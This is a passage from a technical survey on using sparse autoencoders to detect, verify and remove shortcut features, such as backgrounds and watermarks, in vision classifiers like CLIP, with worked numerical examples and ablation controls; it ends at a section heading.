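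Neither score takes into account whether the classifier reads the feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, who worked with language models, multiply the difference in means by $\langle w,n_j\rangle$, where $w$ holds the weights of a linear classifier. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted this score to zero-shot CLIP, which has no such weights. Their method, DIAL, uses the embedding $t_a$ of a text that names the cue $a$:

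$$S_j(a)=\Bigl(\frac{1}{|P_a|}\sum_{i\in P_a} f_j(x_i)-\frac{1}{|N_a|}\sum_{i\in N_a} f_j(x_i)\Bigr)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(n_j,t_a).$$

CLIP sorts the images into $P_a$ (with the cue) and $N_a$ (without it) by comparing each image with a prompt that names the cue and with the negation of that prompt. Someone therefore has to name the cue, but the images don't need to be labeled by hand. DIAL then takes features from the top of the list until they account for a chosen share of the total score. That share was 30% for celebrity faces and 65% to 75% for Waterbirds, where the cue is presumably spread over more features.

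If the text "water background" has a similarity of 0.05 to the sky direction in the table, 0.30 to open water and 0.20 to harbour, their DIAL scores are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.12, and the sky drops from first place to third. In the tests by Yalavarthi and colleagues, though, ranking by the activation difference alone led to nearly the same accuracy as the full score, while ranking by text similarity alone usually did worse.

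The result therefore depends mostly on how well CLIP sorts the images. If CLIP associates gulls with the sea, it may put a gull on a lawn into the water set, and gull features will then look like water features. Yalavarthi and colleagues also suspect that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture.

### Scores for an unknown shortcut

All of these scores require someone to name the cue, through image labels or a prompt, so they can only locate features that represent a known shortcut. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better used to discover unknown concepts. They accept that other methods may be more effective for acting on concepts that people can already specify. But in a search for spurious correlations in an existing model, nobody can specify the concept beforehand, because it is what the search is meant to find.

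One way to search is to replace the cue label with the class label and rank features by how much more active they are in one class than in the other. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-rays, then has a language model rate the top 120 features. The top features include ones for the object as well as ones for the shortcut, and someone still has to tell them apart, because the two kinds can have identical scores on perfectly confounded data.

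DIAL+, a variant of DIAL, tries to separate them automatically by concentrating on suspect images. For every image, it sets each feature to zero in turn and records which removals change the zero-shot prediction. It then picks the suspect images, using predicted classes in place of true ones. An image is suspect if its embedding is closer to the centre of a different class than to the centre of its predicted class, or if its nearest neighbours (10 or 25 of them, depending on the dataset) mostly have a different prediction. Finally, DIAL+ counts how many predictions each feature changes within the suspect set $S$:

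$$\nu_j=\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{removing feature } j \text{ changes the prediction for image } i\bigr].$$

It treats the features with the highest counts as the shortcut.

A high count is weak evidence because many suspect images probably lie near the boundary between two classes, where removing a plumage feature can change the prediction as easily as removing a water feature. The count can also miss a cue that the SAE has spread over many features. DIAL+ depends on the shortcut images being unusual. If every gull in the collection is over the sea, a sea background is typical of gull images, so they don't stand out.

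Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, start from $R_j(x)$, an estimate of how much feature $j$ contributes to the prediction for image $x$ (activation times gradient, which the next section explains). They look for two kinds of surprise. One is a feature with a high $R_j$ whose top images match none of the words on a list of expected concepts. The other is a feature that contributes far more to one image than it normally does for the class. To find these, they compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of $R_j$ over training images of the class and flag the feature if

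$$z=\frac{R_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3 .$$

They applied this to images that CLIP confidently assigned to an ImageNet class they didn't belong to, inspected the flagged features by hand, and found more than 220 failures. Some came from writing in the image or other spurious visual cues, and others from ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

The z-score is best at finding rare cues. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to every image with the cue and 0 to every other image, and a share $q$ of the class's training images has the cue. Then $\mu_j=q$ and $\sigma_j=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so a new image with the cue gets

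$$z=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} .$$

The z-score exceeds 3 only if $q$ is below 10%. About 30% of the hummingbird photographs in ImageNet show at least part of a feeder, which gives a z-score of about 1.5. The rule would miss the feeder unless the feeder contributed much more to the new image than usual.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* has the opposite requirement, that a cue be rare in unbiased images. It replaces SAEs with transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a layer computes rather than the activation itself. A feature that is strongly connected to the class and often active with it counts as legitimate, while one that is often active but weakly connected is probably common to many classes. Shortcuts are strongly connected but rarely active. A real part of the object that photographs seldom show, such as the underside of a wing, could be mistaken for a shortcut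 because it fits the same pattern.

| Score | What someone has to supply | Can it find an unknown shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, with and without the cue | Cue labels, plus class labels to choose the threshold | No |
| Pearson correlation with the cue | Cue and class labels for as few as 50 images | No |
| DIAL | The name of the cue | No |
| Difference in means between classes | Class labels | Yes |
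| DIAL+ | Class names | Yes |
| Contribution far above the class's usual level | Class labels for reference images | Yes |
| Strong connection but rare co-occurrence | Fairly unbiased images of the class | Yes |

### High scores by chance

With many features and few images, some features will score well by luck. Suppose that none of the 49,152 features has anything to do with the cue, and that we have 200 labelled images. Each correlation then follows a roughly normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{200}\approx 0.071$. A normal variable lands more than 4.1 standard deviations above its mean about once in 48,000 draws. Among 49,152 features we should therefore expect about one correlation above

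$$4.1\times 0.071\approx 0.29 .$$

With only 50 images, the largest chance correlation would be above 0.5.

The harbour feature in the earlier table has a correlation of 0.23 on 200 images. It is a real water feature, but in a dictionary of this size about 30 unrelated features would score at least as high by chance. Chance would not produce the open-water feature's correlation of 0.85.

The normal approximation is also poor for rare features, and most SAE features are zero on most images. Suppose 100 of the 200 images show the cue, and a feature unrelated to the cue is active on just five of the 200. There is a 3% chance that all five show the cue. If every feature in the dictionary were like this, about 1,500 of them would still appear to respond only to the cue.

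Shuffling the labels gives a threshold that doesn't rely on the approximation. One assigns the cue labels to the images at random, records the highest correlation over all the features, and repeats this a thousand times. A feature whose correlation with the real labels exceeds nearly all of these maximums is probably not a fluke. One can also rank the features on half of the images and rescore only the top few on the other half.

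Using more images also reduces the largest correlation expected by chance, which would be about 0.06 with all 4,795 Waterbirds training images. This is an advantage of ranking by class, since every training image already has a class label, while cue labels are usually scarce. But the extra images don't help with features that matter only for waterbirds on land, because the training set has only 56 such images.

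### Reading a feature from its images

Someone then has to work out what each feature on the shortlist represents, usually from the images that activate it most strongly. For the SAE features that Joseph and colleagues selected, these images show blond hair, land or water backgrounds, or written words.

Browsing top images can lead to a discovery even without a score. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a review of the 64 strongest activations of each feature in an SAE for Grounding DINO, an object detector. One feature responded to hands and appeared to influence detections of handheld objects, such as knives and phones, even in images where the object was missing or hard to see.

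A feature's top images are misleading when they share several cues. A reviewer who sees gulls over the sea and writes down "gull" will keep the feature as legitimate, although it may represent the sea. Group labels make this easy to check. Suppose the feature's mean activation is 5.0 for waterbirds on water, 4.6 for landbirds on water, 0.4 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for landbirds on land. The feature follows the water, and gulls fill the top images only because landbirds on water are rare. Without group labels, the reviewer can check whether the feature activates on a few photographs of the sea without gulls.

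Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how well different kinds of evidence explain a feature. They sampled 1,000 features, and for each one chose five pairs of images that were similar overall but differed strongly in that feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then guessed which image in each pair had the higher activation. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for DINOv3 on two bird collections, a car collection and ImageNet:

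| Evidence shown to the model | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus redrawn images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding images with low activation made the largest difference for birds and cars, about six percentage points, so a reviewer should also look at images where the feature is inactive. However, Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so the results may not hold for habitat features, which are the ones that matter in Waterbirds.

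To make the redrawn images, they turn one feature up or down in the patch vectors, and a decoder turns the changed vectors back into a picture. The top images for one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Turning it up made the tail whiter, which is fairly strong evidence that it represents the pale color. The method isn't fully reliable, though. When they passed redrawn images back through the encoder, single patch features had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

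A map of the active patches can also mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one image, its strongest activation was on a patch of floor. They traced this activation back through the network to the input and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fires only when an image contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. Someone relying on the map might have called it a floor feature and removed it as background.

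Han and colleagues manually inspected the first 100 features of each layer. In layer 22, about 14% were active in places that didn't match the cause of their activation, while such features were rare before layer 9. To test the tracing, they started with a blank image and added patches from the original image one at a time. Adding the patches that the tracing ranked highest restored a feature's activation better than adding the patches where the feature was most active. Tracing requires an extra backward pass through the network, so it suits a shortlist of features better than a whole dictionary.

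### Text labels and language-model raters

Since interpreting features by hand is slow, many researchers have software name them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several approaches, developed mostly for neurons. An early one uses images in which people have marked every object, and picks the concept whose marked areas best overlap the regions where the neuron is active. Others combine concepts, as in "cat OR dog", or have a language model describe the images that activate the neuron most.

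Dreyer and colleagues use a second CLIP model as the labeller. They average its embeddings of a feature's top images into a vector $\bar x_j$, and score each text $t$ on a fixed list by

$$s_j(t)=\mathrm{sim}(\bar x_j,t)-\mathrm{sim}(\bar x_j,t_{\text{empty}}),$$

where $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The feature gets the label with the highest score. Subtracting the empty prompt doesn't affect which label wins, because it lowers every score by the same amount. It does show when even the best label is a bad fit, since a negative score means that the label fits worse than no text at all.

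The label can only come from the list. Dreyer and colleagues used the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and found features for clip art, game renderings and US states that no name described well. Their first rule uses such mismatches to find surprising features, but it will miss a bird-feeder feature if "bird feeder" is on the list, because the label then fits. A list restricted to the parts and colours of birds would work better for that search.

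Shared cues are also a problem for automatic labels. The average embedding of many images of gulls at sea is close to both "gull" and "sea", and the labelling model may associate the two. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations may affect their labeller. They also found that the top images for most features looked little alike, which makes any short label doubtful. Features with stronger activations were more coherent (correlation 0.75), so a list of strongly active features should be easier to interpret than a random sample.

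*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that the instructions given to a language model can bias or limit the labels it writes. The paper therefore avoids language models and uses image-tagging, detection and segmentation software to outline the objects in each image. It labels a feature only if the feature's active region overlaps enough with one of these objects. This works for objects, but presumably not for a colour cast or a camera angle.

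A language model can also judge whether a feature belongs to a given concept. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on features from language models. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five text passages that activated a feature most and the five words that the feature promoted most, and asked it to rate the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with human ratings by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They had refined the prompt using 60 hand-labelled examples, so agreement on new examples could be lower.

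The model often gave a 0 to features that were related to the concept, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as a match. A low threshold also makes sense in a search for shortcuts, because a person can quickly dismiss a harmless feature on the shortlist but will never see a shortcut that the rater left out.

### Cues that people can reasonably dispute

People can agree on what a feature represents and still disagree about whether it is a shortcut. This difficulty is easy to miss in Waterbirds, because its backgrounds are artificial and a gull pasted into a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. In real photographs, habitat is evidence of species, so a birdwatcher who sees a distant white bird over the open sea is right to think of a gull before a dove. A classifier for coastal surveys could reasonably use habitat in the same way, but one for photographs from a rescue centre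 should not, because the surroundings there are unrelated to the species. Similarly, for the hand feature in Grounding DINO, a hand is a good reason to think that a blurry rectangle is a phone, but not to report a phone when the hand is empty.

It is harder to judge whether redness in photographs of skin is a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier for melanoma on the embeddings of a medical CLIP model. Features for red and pink tones were among those that counted most strongly against melanoma. The researchers treated the red tone as a background artefact and retrained the classifier to depend on it less. Afterwards, one of the colour features counted in favour of melanoma, which they consider valid if the redness is in the lesion itself. Some melanomas lack dark pigment and look pink or red.

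A dermatologist might therefore want the classifier to ignore redness in the skin around a lesion but not in the lesion itself. Removing features can do this only if the dictionary has a separate feature for each. Dreyer and colleagues trained their SAE on the CLS token, so their dictionary may well have a single feature for both.

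## Checking that the classifier uses the feature

Finding a feature for water shows that the backbone represents water, but the classifier's answer may not depend on that feature. A backbone such as CLIP represents thousands of properties of an image, and a classifier built on it may use only a few.

### Encoded and used

Lim and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a few extra input tokens for each task. On half the classes of a flower collection, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56% to 88%. Yet an average of 10.8 features per class were highly active both with and without MaPLe, and almost none were highly active in only one of the two. The two classifiers encoded nearly the same things about a flower but used them differently, so nobody could have told them apart from their top features. (The SAE was trained on ordinary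 CLIP, so it may lack features for anything new that MaPLe introduced.)

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) assigns each concept two directions, one for reading it from an activation and one for writing it in. An SAE has a similar pair, since one set of weights computes $f_j$ and the direction $n_j$ adds the feature to the reconstruction. The reading direction shows which patches contain water, but testing whether the output depends on water requires changing the activation along the writing direction and measuring how the output changes.

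A feature that is easy to interpret may not matter much to the classifier's predictions. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared several ways of finding directions and saw that the more interpretable directions tended to influence predictions somewhat less, perhaps because they affect fewer classes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even an SAE that has learned exactly the right direction for a feature can fail to activate it when the feature is present.

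### A linear example

For a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, the check takes only arithmetic. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a gull in a bamboo forest. Let $w$ be its weights for "waterbird" minus its weights for "landbird", so that a positive score means "waterbird". One unit of feature $j$ changes the score by $\langle w,n_j\rangle$, and the feature's contribution is this number times its activation. For brevity, assume that the constants cancel.

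| Part of the embedding | Activation | Effect of one unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| White plumage | 2.0 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Bamboo forest | 3.0 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| Soft light | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | −0.3 |
| Score | | | −1.5 |

The classifier wrongly predicts "landbird". Soft light is the most active feature, but the classifier doesn't use it. To remove the forest feature, we subtract its part from the original embedding:

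$$x'=x-f_j(x)\,n_j .$$

The score rises by 3.6 to +2.1, and the prediction changes to "waterbird". The classifier was using the forest.

Now suppose that a second SAE, trained on the same backbone, reproduces only a third of the forest. Its forest feature has activation 1.0 and contributes −1.2. The other −2.4 moves into the reconstruction error, which now contributes −2.7. The score is still −1.5, because the classifier reads the same embedding as before. But the two SAEs give different results when we start to edit:

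| What the classifier receives | Score with the first SAE | Score with the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Forest feature removed, error kept | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| Reconstruction, nothing removed | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Reconstruction, forest feature removed | +2.4 | +2.4 |

With the second SAE, the prediction stays "landbird" after we remove the forest feature. Someone might conclude that the forest hardly matters, although the classifier depends on it exactly as much as before. Discarding the reconstruction error can lead us to overestimate the feature's effect instead. The prediction is then correct before we remove anything, so an experimenter who compares only the original embedding with the last row will credit the forest feature with a correction that came partly from poor reconstruction.

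The same thing happens when an SAE spreads a cue over several features. If three forest features contribute −1.2 each, removing any one of them leaves the score at −0.3, while removing all three brings it to +2.1. So an ablation that changes the prediction is good evidence that the classifier uses the feature, but the classifier may still use the cue even if an ablation doesn't change the prediction.

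The unexplained part of a score can be small. Doumanoglou and colleagues, who didn't use an SAE, report a class score of 19.7 for a photograph that a ResNet-18 classified as a baseball field. Their directions accounted for all but about 0.28 of that score.

### Activation times gradient

Zero-shot CLIP is harder to check because the features' contributions to the class score don't add up linearly. After the last layer, CLIP normalises the CLS token, projects it into the space shared with text, and takes its cosine similarity with a text embedding. The normalisation and the cosine similarity both depend on the whole activation, so the effect of one feature depends on the others.

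One could set each feature to zero in turn and recompute the similarity. Dreyer and colleagues estimate the result from the slope instead. If $y(x,t)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and text $t$, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$R_j(x,t)=y(x,t)-y(x,t)\big|_{f_j=0}\;\approx\; f_j\,\frac{\partial y(x,t)}{\partial f_j}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. If the classifier is linear, the estimates are exact and equal the contributions in the gull example.

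For the CLS token of the last layer they also work out what the slope contains. Let $z$ be the final image embedding and $v_j$ the feature's direction after the same normalisation and projection. If the constant that the normalisation adds is small, then

$$R_j(x,t)\approx c_j\,f_j(x)\,\bigl[\mathrm{sim}(v_j,t)-\mathrm{sim}(v_j,z)\,y(x,t)\bigr],$$

where $c_j$ is a positive factor that depends on the lengths of the vectors.

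The first term in the brackets, $\mathrm{sim}(v_j,t)$, is the score from an older technique called Logit Lens. Logit Lens treats the feature as if it were the only thing in the activation, so the feature gets the same score for a given text on every image, even on images where it is inactive. Activation times gradient also takes into account how active the feature is and subtracts a correction for the rest of the image.

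As an invented example of the correction, suppose the water direction has a similarity of 0.25 to the text "a photo of a gull". In a picture of a gull on a beach with a strip of water, the embedding has a similarity of 0.10 to the water direction and 0.20 to the text. The bracket is $0.25-0.10\times 0.20=0.23$, so adding water raises the match with the text. In a picture of open sea, the two similarities are 0.95 and 0.28, and the bracket is $0.25-0.95\times 0.28\approx -0.02$. The embedding already points almost entirely towards water, so adding more would slightly lower the match. Logit Lens gives 0.25 for both pictures.

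Zero-shot classification picks the closest of several texts, so a feature's attribution for one text isn't enough to tell whether the feature affects the prediction. A water feature that raises the similarity to "waterbird" and "landbird" by the same amount has no effect on the choice between them. The difference $R_j(x,t_{\text{waterbird}})-R_j(x,t_{\text{landbird}})$ shows whether the feature raises the similarity to one more than to the other.

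To test the attributions, Dreyer and colleagues ran CLIP on 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the text. In the deletion test, they set the ten features with the highest attribution to zero one after another and recorded how far the similarity between image and text fell. In the insertion test, they started with every feature at zero and restored them in the same order. If the attribution method is good, the similarity should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second.

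Activation times gradient did well in both the deletion and insertion tests. Multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score worked about as well for deletion but often worse for insertion, perhaps because interactions between features matter more when only a few are present. Logit Lens alone did worse, and a random order of the active features did worst. Ranking by activation alone was unreliable. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the similarity or even lowered it. Integrated gradients, which averaged the gradient over ten steps in this test, was generally better when many features were deleted, but it takes about ten times as much computation.

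They also tried averaging the attributions over a set of reference images and deleting the same features from every image of a class. The averages were much less useful when the reference images were chosen at random instead of from that class, so someone looking for a shortcut in "hummingbird" should average over pictures of hummingbirds.

These tests show that the attributions predict how ablation changes the similarity. They provide little information about the reconstruction error, because a shortcut without a feature can't appear in a ranking of features.

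### What the outlier rule found in CLIP

The outlier rule from the previous section flags features by these attributions. Dreyer and colleagues estimated the normal level for each class from about 200 training images, and the failures they found in CLIP fall into four groups, with 232 cases in all:

| Cause | Cases | Change in AUROC with better prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
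| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Other spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 |

AUROC is the probability that a random image of the class scores higher than a random misleading one. The better prompts combine the full ImageNet class name with templates such as "an image of a". They help most with ambiguous words, presumably because a longer name can specify which kind of crane is meant, but they don't help with the visual cues.

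About two thirds of the cases (154) come from the wording of the class name, so they aren't shortcuts in the sense used here. If CLIP matches a construction crane to the word "crane", it has recognised the object correctly, and rewriting the prompt can fix the problem. The other 78 cases are more like the feeder and hospital tag examples.

The researchers also compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings, adding 50 of the ImageNet shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues found. Text prompts were more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, but much worse on ambiguous words and text in images. Larger CLIP models had fewer failures of both kinds.

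This fits the two origins of shortcuts described in the first section, because task labels can add shortcuts to a linear classifier but not to a text prompt. However, ambiguities in English affect only the text prompt.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the test cases put both text prompts and linear classifiers at a disadvantage. The 232 cases are images on which text prompts had already failed, and the 50 added shortcuts came from a classifier trained on ImageNet, which hurts linear classifiers. The direction of the result is plausible, but I wouldn't read much into the size of the gap.

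### Watermark features

Watermarks and printed text are obvious candidates for shortcuts, and several studies have found units that respond to them. The studies vary a lot in how much they show about whether the classifier uses those units.

In a larger CLIP model, Dreyer and colleagues found an SAE feature for watermarks, along with features for image captions, car logos, electronics brands and the letter O or digit 0. They selected features that were strongly active on their top images and matched no ImageNet-21k class name well. This shows that CLIP encodes watermarks, but not that any prediction depends on them, because they used activation as a stand-in for relevance when selecting features. In their own deletion tests, they found that activation alone is a poor guide to relevance.

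*Mark My Words* (2023) examined individual units, not SAE features, in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. A large share of the units before the output layer could distinguish images with Chinese watermarks from images without them. Again, this is evidence that the networks encode the watermarks, not that they use them. For evidence of use, the paper cites an earlier measurement by other researchers, in which adding transparent Chinese watermarks to the ImageNet validation images lowered performance by 10.6% on average. This drop shows that watermarks affect the networks' predictions, but it doesn't identify the units responsible.

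To confirm a watermark feature, one would combine the two kinds of evidence: add a watermark to ordinary photographs, check that the prediction changes, and check that removing the feature undoes the change. Suppose that the score of some class comes out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Feature intact | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same photograph with a watermark | 4.0 | 1.6 |

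The watermark raises the score by 3.0 with the feature intact and by 0.6 with it removed. About 80% of the watermark's effect therefore depends on this feature, and the rest must pass through other features or the reconstruction error. Removing the feature doesn't change the plain photograph's score, so the removal isn't simply damaging the classifier.

### Editing a feature

The best-known feature edit on images is by Stevens and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier for 200 bird species on CLIP's CLS token, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. They then selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found the SAE feature that was most active there. The images that activated this feature most strongly showed blue feathers. When they turned the feature down, the prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

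They did the same with three other birds. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the classifier's prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, which has a gray chest. Suppressing a feature for dark chest markings changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks the black necklace. Suppressing a feature for red feathers changed it from purple finch to field sparrow.

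These edits are more informative than a change in prediction alone, because the new species differs from the old one in the way the feature's label suggests. But a similar species may already be the classifier's second choice for that photograph, in which case almost any disturbance could produce it. One could test this by removing other active features from the same image and checking whether the classifier still predicts the nutcracker. The examples are single images without this comparison, so they show that an edit can work but not how often it does.

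Stevens and colleagues also edited DINOv2 features for a classifier that labels every patch of a scene. When they suppressed a sand feature in all patches, the patches labeled "sand" became "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed. This is a useful check for side effects because the edit could have changed labels anywhere in the picture. In another scene, suppressing a car feature removed the cars from the predicted labels, but also a van.

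A changed prediction still doesn't fully identify the visible property that the feature responds to. Blue feathers and glossy feathers might activate the same feature, and removing it could change the prediction in either case. Gu and colleagues address this with the redrawn images described in the previous section. Their decoder can only redraw from patch vectors, so they trace a feature of the CLS token back to the patch features that support it. They score each patch feature by its activation times its effect on the CLS feature, then change the patches along the highest-scoring directions.

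How far to turn a feature down is a choice, too. Gu and colleagues use

$$x'=x+(\gamma-1)\,f_j(x)\,n_j ,$$

where $\gamma=1$ changes nothing, $\gamma=0$ removes the feature and a negative $\gamma$ subtracts more than was there. Going below zero makes an effect easier to see, but it may also create activations that no photograph produces, and the classifier's response to those says less about how it handles real images.

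### Editing the image

Changing the image tests the whole classifier, including whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. If the classifier's label for a gull on a lawn changes to "waterbird" when only the lawn is replaced with water, the classifier uses the background, whatever the SAE's dictionary contains. Dreyer and colleagues recoloured photographs to test whether their skin-lesion classifier used the red tone. An image edit can't show which feature is responsible, however.

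Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both kinds of edit on the same features. The classifier, a ConvNeXt convolutional network, recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma picked eight readable features, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, and took the 50 patches where each was most active. One edit blurred a 3-by-3 block of patches around the chosen patch. The other set the feature to zero everywhere in the image.

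| Edit | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur around the feature's patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur around a random patch | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Feature set to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Random feature set to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

The features marked regions that affected the classification, but removing the features themselves did almost nothing. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft is spread over many features and places. The blur covers up to nine of the 49 positions in the feature map and removes everything in them, not just the landing gear, so blurring alone would have made the eight features look far more influential than they are. We can't tell how common this is from eight hand-picked features in one classifier, but the result is a good reason not to accept a heatmap or a blurred patch as proof that a feature matters.

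Blurring can also mislead because a blurred patch is unusual. Cleaner tests use pairs of images that differ in one property. Klotz and colleagues built such pairs artificially, for example by changing a bird's belly from solid to striped. They checked whether the features matched to the added property switched on and those matched to the removed one switched off. This tests what a feature represents, since a feature that responds only to something often found alongside striped bellies in ordinary photographs shouldn't switch on. Running the classifier on the same pairs would also test whether it uses the feature.

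Automatically generated edits need to be checked before anyone relies on them. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares methods that edit an image of a face until a classifier changes its prediction about blond hair. Two methods, DiME and ACE, changed most predictions through faint, low-contrast alterations. Another often added masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. Such edits change the prediction without changing the hair.

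Real photographs avoid editing artefacts, and Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two situations to test with them. In one, the cue appears without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. In the other, two classes share the cue but one has it more often. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier that associates them with one class may mislabel images of the other. Testing only with images of the cue by itself would miss this second problem.

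### Controls to ask for

An ablation result is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. These are the comparisons that matter most:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The reconstruction with no feature removed | The change came from the SAE's reconstruction error |
| Random active features, removed in the same number | Removing almost anything would have had this effect |
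| Individual neurons, chosen by the same score | The SAE was unnecessary |
| An image with only the cue changed | The feature has the wrong label, or the cue doesn't matter |

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction can noticeably lower accuracy on its own. When Lim and colleagues did this with CLIP, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82% before they had removed any features. Without the reconstruction as a baseline, they would have attributed this loss of 3.4 percentage points to whatever they removed next. Sharma measured the effect of each ablation against the reconstruction for the same reason.

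Random features are a fair control only if they are active. Most are inactive, so their value is already zero and setting them to zero changes nothing. This probably explains why the random features in Sharma's table had no effect. Dreyer and colleagues used a random order of active features, which is a stricter test. An even stricter test would use random features that contribute about as much to the length of the activation as the suspected feature does, because a large edit can change a prediction just because of its size.

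Lim and colleagues found that removing the features most often active for a class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, had little effect until many were removed. This shows that the class's top features matter for recognising it, but not whether they represent the object or a shortcut.

Researchers seldom compare the effects of editing SAE features with the effects of editing neurons. Dreyer and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons and principal components, but only on the variety of concepts. The SAE's features received 5,363 different labels, while the principal components received fewer than 500. This variety helps in finding a shortcut. To learn whether removing SAE features is also more precise than removing neurons, researchers would need to try each on the same classifier and compare the results.

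Side effects are worth measuring too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the drop in the targeted feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the edit changed the targeted feature about as much as it changed the others on average. For a classifier, one could compare the edit's effect on images with the cue to its effect on similar images without it.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that interventions don't rule out chance findings, because someone who ablates thousands of features will find some that appear to matter by luck. It helps to measure the change in the score as well as the number of changed predictions, and to repeat the test for the best features on new images.

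## Removing the features and measuring the gain on Waterbirds, CelebA and written text

After confirming that a classifier uses a feature, we can remove the feature from the test images and measure accuracy by group. In published results on Waterbirds, removing features raised worst-group accuracy by about 1 to 37 percentage points.

### Zeroing features and projecting them out

Let $K$ be the set of features to remove. As before, zeroing subtracts each feature's own part from the activation:

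$$x'=x-\sum_{j\in K} f_j(x)\,n_j .$$

Projection removes everything that points in the same directions, whichever feature it came from. If the columns of $Q$ have length one, are at right angles to each other and span the same subspace as the directions in $K$, then

$$x'=x-\alpha\,QQ^{\top}x ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. If all the directions in the dictionary were at right angles, the two methods would agree at $\alpha=1$, apart from the constant and the reconstruction error. In practice, the directions overlap.

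As an invented example, suppose an embedding contains open water with activation 2, a harbour with activation 1 and white plumage with activation 3. The open-water direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harbour direction and 0.2 with the plumage direction, and we have selected only the open-water feature for removal. These are the amounts that point along the open-water direction:

| | From open water | From harbour | From plumage | Total |
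|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Open water set to zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Open water projected out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After zeroing, a classifier that uses the open-water direction still receives 1.2 units along it, half from the harbour and half from the plumage. We wanted to remove the harbour's contribution and keep the plumage's, but projection removes both.

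Yalavarthi and colleagues compared zeroing with projection on Waterbirds, CelebA and a collection of satellite images, and found projection much more effective. They suggest that zeroing leaves behind related features that the selection missed, like the harbour here. They also warn that projection can damage legitimate features that lie close to the shortcut.

Removing more directions does more damage to the embedding. Projecting out a random $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional embedding removes, on average, a share $r/d$ of a vector's squared length. Projecting out 100 of 512 dimensions would therefore remove about a fifth, even if the directions had nothing to do with backgrounds. DIAL limits the damage by dropping the selected directions least similar to their average, and by editing only images whose prediction doesn't fit the images around them.

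### Zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds and CelebA

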